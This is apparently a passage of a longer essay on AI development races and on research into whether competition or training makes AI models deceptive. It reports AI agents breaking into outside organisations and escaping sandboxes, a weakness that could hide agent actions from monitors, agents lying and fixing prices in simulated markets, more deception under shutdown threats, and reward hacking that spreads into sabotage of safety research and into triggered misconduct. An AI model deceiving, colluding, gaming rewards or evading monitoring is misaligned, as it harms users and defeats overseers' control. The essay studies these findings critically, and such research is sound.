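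We can't tell what Anthropic wants from its decision to drop the pledge, because Alder and Birch could both drop it and give the reason that Anthropic gave. Alder would drop it if its director believed that a pause would hand the lead to someone less careful, and Birch would drop it to avoid the cost of pausing. The change does show how little a racer's own promises bind it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old commitment was to pause whenever Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote it before reaching the higher levels. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, so everyone involved in changing the policy is also part of the race.

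### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for such conditions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run began.

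Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although OpenAI found no easy route that would also have evaded its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

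The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training restarted without internet access, and that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

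OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a release is a different sacrifice from stopping training, because a laboratory can keep learning from a model it does not sell.

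On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next pause, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, but kept its existing models on sale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to areas such as alignment.

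| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Followed its models' breaches of three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
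| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past the planned October date |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

No company in these cases announced that it would stop only if its rivals did. OpenAI tied its return in October to its own repairs, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied by January. This is some evidence against the claim that a developer can't stop unless everyone stops. But the pauses were short. An 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a six-week pause uses up almost half. The August pauses also overlapped, so OpenAI and Anthropic lost less ground to each other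 than to other developers.

Rivals may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price of $83. If UNN is right, this pressure shortened the wait by at least 46 days, but it may not have changed what Amodei thinks is safe.

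The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. According to UNN, a METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling required by the company's definition of a highly capable model, but the definition also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. So Anthropic could be getting a great deal of help from its models before any promise to delay applied.

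These pauses show that large laboratories can interrupt their most valuable work, fix a problem and start again under stricter rules. They are weak evidence about whether a winner would stop racing, because each company still had rivals and most of the work was due to restart. Stopping for a year while a competitor caught up would be a much harder test.

The pauses are also weak evidence of what the companies ultimately want. Birch's director, who wants to rule, would also stop training agents that escape from their restrictions, since such agents threaten the director's control and their attacks on other companies could lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of concern for others because no incident forced it. Yet Birch's director would share both of its stated purposes, since better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the model and better alignment makes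 the model more likely to do what its owner wants. Only a precaution that sacrificed the company's lead and gave it nothing in return, such as giving its best security tools to a close rival, could help distinguish Alder from Birch.

### Slowing down together

Before Anthropic delayed its own model, Amodei had requested an exemption from antitrust law so that competing laboratories could discuss limits on the pace of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the American government to "mediate or at least enable" this cooperation.

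Such an agreement could help for the same reason it would help Carlsmith's two humane civilisations, which both lose when they use up resources competing. But a cartel would also want a joint limit on output, because less competition means higher prices. Yildirim notes that the companies' interest in antitrust law has made many people suspicious of their motives. Even an agreement to stop would therefore leave their goals in doubt.

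The suspicion soon reached the courts. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) of agreeing to slow AI, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A developer that sincerely wants to stop with its rivals therefore takes a legal risk by saying so, which gives it another reason to carry on, unrelated to ruthless goals.

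The companies' joint steps have been more modest. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that their September talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow development, and that OpenAI thought the talks needed no exemption. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes negotiations over a binding contract for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's commercial models, which they had not completed by 22 September. UNN reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

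Outside testing of this kind makes conduct easier to observe, which could make later promises more believable, but it doesn't by itself limit anyone's speed. In the United States, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable, the exemption would cover warnings between companies, while Amodei had asked for permission to discuss how fast they should go.

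## AI systems observed and trained in competition

Outsiders studying how a company raced have to rely on what it published and what its staff will tell them. Researchers who make AI systems compete can read every message, compare it with the facts and run the contest again. They can also start identical copies of a system under different conditions, so they don't have to worry that the more ruthless ones chose to compete.

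Most of these experiments use language models and follow one of three designs. Some researchers put fixed models into a contest and record how the models behave. Others let the models revise their own written instructions after competing. Others train models to win, which changes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

The three designs differ in what could persist after the competition. A fixed model keeps the same weights, so a fresh copy will behave as it did before. Revised instructions last until someone deletes them. Training changes the weights, and the model keeps those changes in whatever work it does next, so only training could change the model itself.

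### Fixed models running rival businesses

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each run usually has four AI agents, which manage competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The agents set prices, order stock, see each other's prices and stock levels, and can send each other money, products and private emails. Each agent's score is its own profit.

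The instructions told the agents to run their businesses profitably. Li and colleagues searched the 52 of 58 archived sets of instructions that were machine-readable and found nothing that encouraged or forbade deception or collusion.

Over 20 simulated years, 13 models sent each other 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues labelled 12.6% of them misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, a threat or manipulation, or a proposal to fix prices or divide up customers. Every run contained misaligned emails, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. In one, an agent proposed that rivals charge the same prices, including $3 for a bottle of water, to protect everyone's margins.

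The researchers checked the emails in three steps. First, a language model sorted them according to a fixed set of definitions, without information about which models had written or received them. Next, it listed each email's claims about matters such as prices, stock and past payments, and ordinary software compared these with the simulator's records. An email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned even if it had passed the first step. Last, the language model checked summaries of the sender's reasoning for signs that the misconduct was intentional.

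When judges from two other developers repeated the whole process, they labelled 11.5% and 10.4% of the emails misaligned. The comparison with human judgement is weaker, because a single researcher labelled only 50 emails. The reported accuracy implies that the researcher found seven misaligned emails, of which the model's first step caught four. The true rate could therefore be higher than 12.6%.

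A false claim can be a mistake, however. An agent that wrongly says it has paid a neighbour may be cheating or may have lost track of its payments. In 73% of the false claims about payments, the agent had looked at its bank record within the previous simulated day, but it may have misread or ignored the record. Among 131 emails that contained false claims and had reasoning available, the main judge found none in which the reasoning confirmed an intention to mislead. If the audited false claims without confirmed intent don't count as misaligned, the misaligned share falls to 7.5%.

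The reasoning summaries could also hide intent, since they leave out much of what the model generated before acting. They did, however, show knowing misrepresentation in 69 emails that had seemed harmless. The agents also kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods in misaligned emails, compared with 31% in neutral ones. Following through on such a promise, for example by sending stock to a partner in a proposed cartel, is quite competent behaviour.

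### What went with misconduct

The odds that an agent's next email to a rival was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails it had received from that rival was misaligned, and 1.58 times as high if the agent's own stock was low. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) An email that otherwise had a 10% chance of being misaligned would have about a 15% chance in either case.

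Neither figure shows what caused the misconduct, because agents were not randomly assigned to receive misaligned emails or run short of stock. An agent that keeps poor records might both run out of stock and make false claims about its deliveries. Two agents discussing a cartel will exchange several misaligned emails because they are having one conversation. Li and colleagues also compared each agent with itself at other times, which reduced the figures to 1.42 and 1.51. This controls for lasting differences between agents but not for causes that vary during the year.

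The result for low stock is also less secure. With the other two judges' labels, the estimate fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither clearly differs from no association. A simulation would allow a much better test. Researchers could restart the same day twice, empty one agent's storeroom in only one run, and compare the emails that followed.

Over a year of competition, the odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their original level by the end. If competition had made the agents more ruthless, the odds should have risen. Bankruptcy may have removed some of the worst-behaved agents, but this can't fully explain the decline, because the odds also fell within individual agents. The agents may have tested their neighbours early on and then settled into a routine.

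The study doesn't show how much of the misconduct came from competition. Li and colleagues compared how 12 of the models performed in competition and when running a business alone. Average profit was $1,447 in competition and $3,076 alone. They did not compare honesty, because an agent on its own has no rivals to email. A fairer baseline would be neighbours who trade stock with each other but serve separate customers.

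Businesses might still choose the models that earn most. This would favour misconduct only if misconduct were profitable or if capable models were less honest. In these data, how much a model earned when working alone had almost no relation to how often its emails were misaligned. This result doesn't show whether misaligned emails brought their senders more profit in the contest.

Other experiments with fixed models changed the incentives. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models played the same game under different stakes. None deceived when the instructions mentioned no threat. When the instructions defined a loss, deception remained rare, at 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% for Qwen 3 and zero for GPT-4o. When they threatened shutdown, the rates rose to 27% for Gemini and 42% for Qwen, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. What a model stands to lose may therefore matter much more than whether it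 is in a contest.

Competition between groups can make agents more cooperative. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) had groups of agents play versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents cooperated most when they met members of their own group repeatedly and their group also competed with others, and less under either condition alone. This resembles the parochial goals in Wang and Wu's model, although these agents had not acquired such goals through selection.

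The Vending-Bench Arena simulation ended after a year, but researchers could easily add a test of carry-over by telling the surviving agents on day 366 that their scores were final and letting them continue trading. The agents would still have their emails and notes, so one might keep deceiving its neighbours out of habit or distrust. Throughout that year, the agents were following an instruction to make a profit, so their conduct is better evidence about how these models pursue an assigned goal than about what they would want without one.

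### Agents that revise their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The second can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. Neither can honestly offer to meet both the deadline and the budget.

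The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders wrote. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compared their statements with their true costs and abilities. After a five-round session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote the text describing its strategy. It did this only once, and its weights never changed.

The six models that Ying and colleagues tested were already deceptive before any revision. With no mention of deception in their instructions, they made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions on average. After the revision they did so in 94%, and their average win rate rose from 6% to 37%.

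The increase in wins is hard to interpret. The figures for unrevised agents are the same as those for contests in which each bidder made one proposal. In those contests, the win rates of the first and second bidders add up to at most 16%, although the client had instructions to name a winner. Ying and colleagues also report that the average share of statements containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. But with one statement per session, that share should have equalled the 88% of sessions with a false claim. It is safer to conclude that the agents deceived clients very often from the start and that a free revision did not make them honest.

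In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues tried to steer the revision. They advised some agents to win by being the best option and warned them that getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. They told others to win at all costs and encouraged them to deceive, and they gave a third group no advice. All the agents were allowed to deceive.

Agents given the honest advice could still win, and Gemini won every contract with it. These agents were the study's honest controls, and they lied in fewer statements, but about 40% of their statements still contained deception. With the advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty requires more rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it is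 a count of false claims.

The researchers tested how well strategies that agents had developed in one scenario worked in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after the advice to deceive, but Qwen won only 67% of them after the honest advice. Agents that had not revised their strategies won between 11% and 22%.

Deception probably transferred better because the same lie works for almost any contract. A bidder can falsely promise to meet any deadline the client sets. An honest bidder must find something in its own offer that the particular client would value, and a good answer for an online shop may be useless for a catering contract.

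Lying also had no later consequences in these contests, despite the warning about reputation. The client never discovered whether the work arrived on time. Heller and Mohlin's model suggests that honest dealing is unstable under such conditions, since deceivers gain more than they lose by deceiving. The advantage might disappear if clients inspected the work or asked previous customers. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that newcomers with other strategies could not displace it, but a single revision by one bidder doesn't test this.

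Some agents also misjudged their own conduct. When Ying and colleagues asked them to assess themselves, they recognised every deceptive statement if they had received no advice or had been advised to be honest. After advice to deceive, Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70%. Kimi described misleading information as ordinary bluffing. This resembles human self-justification, but a language model may produce such excuses because people often write them, even if it has no self-image to protect.

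Agents can also learn to cooperate with rivals at other people's expense. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly improving the agents' instructions led to stable prices through tacit collusion. The strategies also worked in new markets. They were written in ordinary language, so a regulator who obtained the instructions could read them.

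These transfer tests moved agents from one competitive setting to another. They don't show whether a deceptive strategy would affect an agent that had nothing to win. Researchers could find out by giving the revised text to an agent that has to report its own mistakes to a user. Even if the agent lied, the text might be responsible, and deleting the text would restore the original agent.

This makes a race-then-stop plan unusually simple for people who control the instructions, but it may be much harder if the agent revises them itself. The bidders' instructions made winning the contract their goal from the beginning, and the revision changed how they pursued it. An agent that judges each revision by whether it helps it win would have no reason to add a rule for stopping.

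### Models trained to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), competition changed the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about eight billion weights each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

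For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played these people from short descriptions of their lives. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In training with text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about both versions.

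This filters the messages, since the losing versions disappear, but it reshapes the model, which stays in the race and changes.

GPT-4o checked the test messages for five kinds of bad conduct. Its labels matched human labels on 18 of 20 examples for four kinds and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind before training and after each method.

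| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
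| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Relative changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but this was an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could be chance. After text feedback, its disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is hard to explain by chance, though the total is still under 5% of posts. In these cases the trained models broke an explicit instruction to stay truthful, so telling a model to be honest may not be enough.

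Success and worse conduct did not always occur together. After training with text feedback, Llama's disinformation on social media fell from about 80 posts to 57, while its posts won 52.4% of direct comparisons with the untrained model's. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose after rejection fine-tuning, even though the training barely improved its sales, with a win rate of 50.1%. Neither result would be expected if winning simply required bad conduct.

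The effects also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by facts such as age, education and income instead of life stories. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Populism may not be misconduct, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

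In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, real people chose the trained Llama's version 56% of the time, close to the simulated result. But they could not catch false claims by trying the products, so some of the deception that helps in a quick comparison might backfire in a real market.

Competition may not be the main cause of these changes. During training, each message competed with another by the same model, and the reward was an audience's approval. A model trained on ratings of single messages might learn the same exaggerations, because the audience would still like them. El and Zou did not train such a model for comparison.

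The effect of competition also depends on what is rewarded. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model in simulated markets where companies could ruin each other by repeatedly cutting prices and a fraudster could flood the listings under false identities. The training rewarded market stability and fraud detection, and the resulting model scored higher than every other model tested on a combined measure of the two. Its presence as a seller also helped competitors that had not received the training. Learning in a market therefore need not make a model ruthless, but a developer that trains only for sales would have no direct incentive to choose such a reward.

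El and Zou tested their models on new products, candidates and articles, but always in the same three tasks. A model that exaggerates in sales pitches might still answer a medical question honestly, or it might exaggerate there too. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, which they call emergent misalignment. Even if the exaggeration did spread, the model could have learned a style of writing that audiences like without wanting to win them over.

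### Testing a trained model outside the contest

A more recent experiment did test models outside the contest they were trained in. He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three games with hidden roles (*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). In Werewolves, for example, a few players hide their identity while the majority tries to find them. Each game has four to six players, who talk, vote and take other actions until one side wins.

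The models first learned from the winning turns of stronger models. They then played repeatedly, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. They received no separate reward for lying or telling the truth. The four-billion-parameter version raised its win rate against a larger model, Gemma 3, from 33% to 81% in the games it had trained on, and from 39% to 54% in three new ones.

Much of what the trained agents learned was cooperative. They shared information more openly, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated their votes. With longer training, their messages often became formulaic and their habits rigid, and they did worse in new games. Players on the hidden side must still mislead the others, but the rules allow this, so lying there is a legitimate racing strategy.

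Ying and colleagues' finding that deception transfers especially well did not hold for new opponents in these games. The table shows the four-billion-weight model's win rate across all six games before and after reward-based training.

| Side and opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma 3 | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, against an unfamiliar model | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma 3 | 52% | 74% |
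| Hidden side, against an unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The skill of finding hidden players transferred to the unfamiliar model, but the skill of staying hidden did not. The hidden side may have learned tricks that worked only on Gemma. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the contracts changed but the same model always played the client, so a lie that persuaded the client once was likely to work again.

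He and colleagues also had the trained models act as assistants in conversations where the models had a reason to hide bad news. They wanted to see whether restraint or deception learned in the games would carry over when the models had no opponent.

What a model learns in these games could make it more or less honest elsewhere. It might learn restraint, because other players can catch a false statement and vote against whoever made it. Competition with good detection would then make a model more honest. But it might also learn to mislead people in ways that are harder to prove, such as leaving things out. A test that counted only false statements would miss this, even though a user who never hears about a serious problem may be no better off than one who hears a lie about it.

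The conversations also gave the model an incentive to deceive, even though they were outside the game. A model that conceals bad news in them may be following the incentives of its new role. If the model tried to beat people when it had nothing to gain, that would be stronger evidence of a changed goal.

Researchers could use three copies of one model to test whether competition selects for ruthless goals or only ruthless behaviour. They would train the first to beat opponents, train the second to do the same tasks to a fixed standard, and leave the third unchanged. Then they would give each copy an ordinary task for a user and offer to let another system finish it sooner and better. If only the copy trained against opponents refused, and it kept refusing after learning that this would leave the user worse off, a habit of evasive writing could not explain its choice.

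## Whether bad conduct learned in training spreads in AI models

Several research teams have taught a model one kind of misconduct and then examined its behaviour in other tasks. Although the models have no opponents, these experiments are the closest AI equivalent of a test for reshaping, because the researchers know how each model behaved beforehand, choose what to reward, and look for changes where that reward is absent. The models in *Moloch's Bargain*, by contrast, were tested only on new examples of the tasks they had trained on.

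Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model may get a reward whenever its program passes automatic tests. It can pass by solving the problem or by exploiting a weakness in the tests, and training strengthens whichever method worked.

The first evidence that narrow misconduct can spread came from a model trained to imitate examples, without any reward hacking. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. Afterwards about 20% of the model's answers to simple questions unrelated to code were misaligned. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

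A control experiment suggests that the spread depends on the apparent motive as well as the act. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes other copies trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. These copies passed the original tests for broad misconduct. One explanation is that insecure code implies a malicious assistant only if nobody has asked for it.

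Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack, or cheat, on the company's own coding tasks. The models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was permitted in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but their broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

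### Teaching a model to cheat

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail. The instructions mentioned some ways to cheat, and they rewarded the model whenever the tests passed. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

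Some copies received an inoculation prompt during training, and others trained on a version of the problems repaired to make cheating impossible. Each of these conditions had five training runs, because the same training can produce noticeably different models.

Three evaluations then tested for misconduct outside coding. In one, an automated auditor took each model through 101 scenarios and scored it on eight measures, such as deceiving a user or helping with a harmful request. The other two gave the model a chance to protect or extend its own position by wronging someone. The overall score is the average of the ten results, and a higher score is worse.

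Models that learned to cheat scored worse than models that did not. Models given an inoculation prompt also cheated, but they scored about as well as models that had never cheated. The effect of rewarding cheating therefore depended on the instructions the models received about it.

### Approval that gave no protection

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the training and remembers to include it. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could protect a model in advance by changing what it believed about cheating. They generated about 56,000 documents, including imitation news articles and histories, that described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and repair flaws. They trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, then taught it to cheat.

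The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied this view to related questions, and kept to it when questioners argued against it. It also judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

After learning to cheat, the models with documents were more misaligned than those without. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five cheating runs without documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the actual division gives the largest difference. If the documents had no effect, the probability of this would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008. The models with documents also scored worse on all ten measures.

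Part of the gap existed before any cheating. In one of the two scenarios about the model's own position, the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct from about zero to about 0.9. Because that scenario is one of ten measures, it added about 0.09 to the overall score. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why the documents had this effect, and they note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic.

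The table shows the average scores without that scenario.

| Model | Before training on coding problems | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Cheating therefore raised the score about four times as much in the models that approved of it. When models with documents trained on the repaired problems, their score rose only to 0.334, so most of their increase came from cheating rather than from further training. The small increase in the first row calls for caution about the basic effect. Excluding the disputed scenario weakened the difference, but the models that cheated without documents still scored worse than those that had not cheated.

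Jose and Stastny suggest that the original model already associated reward hacking with being a bad AI system, because so much of its training text connects the two. The documents added favourable opinions without removing the association, and may even have strengthened it. To check whether documents could influence later training at all, the researchers wrote another set saying that AI systems that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, models trained on these documents gave more answers based on consequences, while ordinary models did not. The second set could therefore create a new association, though the first had apparently been unable to override an existing one.

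A larger or more specific set of documents might have worked. Jose and Stastny used about 200 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), whereas a model's initial training uses hundreds of billions or trillions. They also tested only one model and one set of coding problems.

### What a sincere racer can learn from this

Suppose that before the race, Alder's director sincerely believes that secrecy and short safety reviews are compatible with humane goals, and publicly defends this view with good answers to every objection. The models with documents started with a similar view, and learning to cheat changed them more than it changed models without it. Sincerely believing that ruthlessness is only a means may therefore do nothing to prevent it from becoming a goal.

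The comparison has limits. The models got their opinion from the equivalent of a few weeks' worth of invented articles, and Jose and Stastny think it was shallow. A director who reached the same conclusion after years of reflection might hold it more deeply. But a listener would have trouble telling a deeply held opinion from a shallow one, since the models also defended theirs under pressure.

Inoculation prompting looks more encouraging for the race-then-stop plan, because it let a model behave ruthlessly in one setting with little effect on its behaviour elsewhere. But the people who set the task had permitted the cheating, so the model was no longer defying them when it cheated. A boxer can punch an opponent without becoming violent at home, partly because both have agreed to the fight. Racers may likewise accept secrecy and long hours as part of the contest. But a regulator has not agreed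 to let Alder deceive it, and the director cannot agree on its behalf.

The results also complicate Bernard Williams's argument that reluctance protects people in politics. A possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", as Golechha, Black and Bloom put it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). If people do something similar, a director who thinks a deception is wrong but carries it out every week may come to accept being a dishonest person. Reluctance would then protect only a director who fairly often refused to deceive because of it. These models can't be used to test this, because training had removed nearly all their reluctance to cheat.

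### An attempt to repeat the result with other models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with four open models. When the instructions described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, but broad misconduct appeared much less consistently. Among the runs with those instructions, the four they list as most misaligned had overall misconduct rates between 4% and 6.4%.

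Most of the misconduct occurred in two scenarios where the model could benefit by wronging someone. In the worst of the four runs, the misconduct rate was 27% in one of these scenarios but 1.2% on questions like those Betley and colleagues used. Some models that had also been trained on documents about reward hacking misbehaved more often, at rates of up to 71% in the same scenario. But the largest model was less misaligned than its comparison models when it received both the documents and the instructions.

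Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. Their tasks had only three exploits, which a model could memorise without learning anything general about cheating. Smaller open models may also have a less developed self-concept, or may not associate cheating with being bad. When the researchers trained one of these models on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, its overall misconduct rose by only about 4%. Some models may be less prone to emergent misalignment, whatever data they are trained on.

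Jose and Stastny also tested inoculation prompting and found "no measurable benefit". Misconduct in the two main scenarios was highest in models that had received inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found.

This is weak evidence that inoculation fails, because each of the six versions of the instructions was run only once, with the smallest model. In another part of the study, two runs of that model differed only in their random starting point, yet their rates in one scenario were 65% and 39%, so a difference between single runs could easily come from such variation. A reply below the post by Golechha and colleagues acknowledges that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much.

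Jose and Stastny's result is more convincing because they repeated each condition, but it also comes from one model. Whether inoculation works probably depends on how strongly the model already associates the conduct with being bad. If the model doesn't associate the two, there may be little misconduct to prevent.

### Misconduct that waits for a reminder

A treatment that seems to work may only make the misconduct harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions and on questions that resembled the harmful training. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These included kinds of bad conduct other than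 poisonous recipes.

The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in some of their other experiments. In the first three rows, the reminder was an instruction to format the answer as code. In the last row, it described the request as material for a class.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good examples | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
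| 90% insecure code, mixed with good examples | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing good and bad examples hid most of the problem without removing it. Giving good examples afterwards worked much better, at least in this experiment. The remaining 0.41% is small compared with the original study, where reminders of coding raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. The last row shows that the control experiment with legitimate requests was less reassuring than it first seemed, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

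Inoculation prompts can themselves trigger the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers in the character of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave his name as its own 31% of the time when questions had the same format as those examples. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing mostly prevented this. But when the instruction appeared again after training, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often had the same effect. A differently worded inoculation prompt left fewer triggers.

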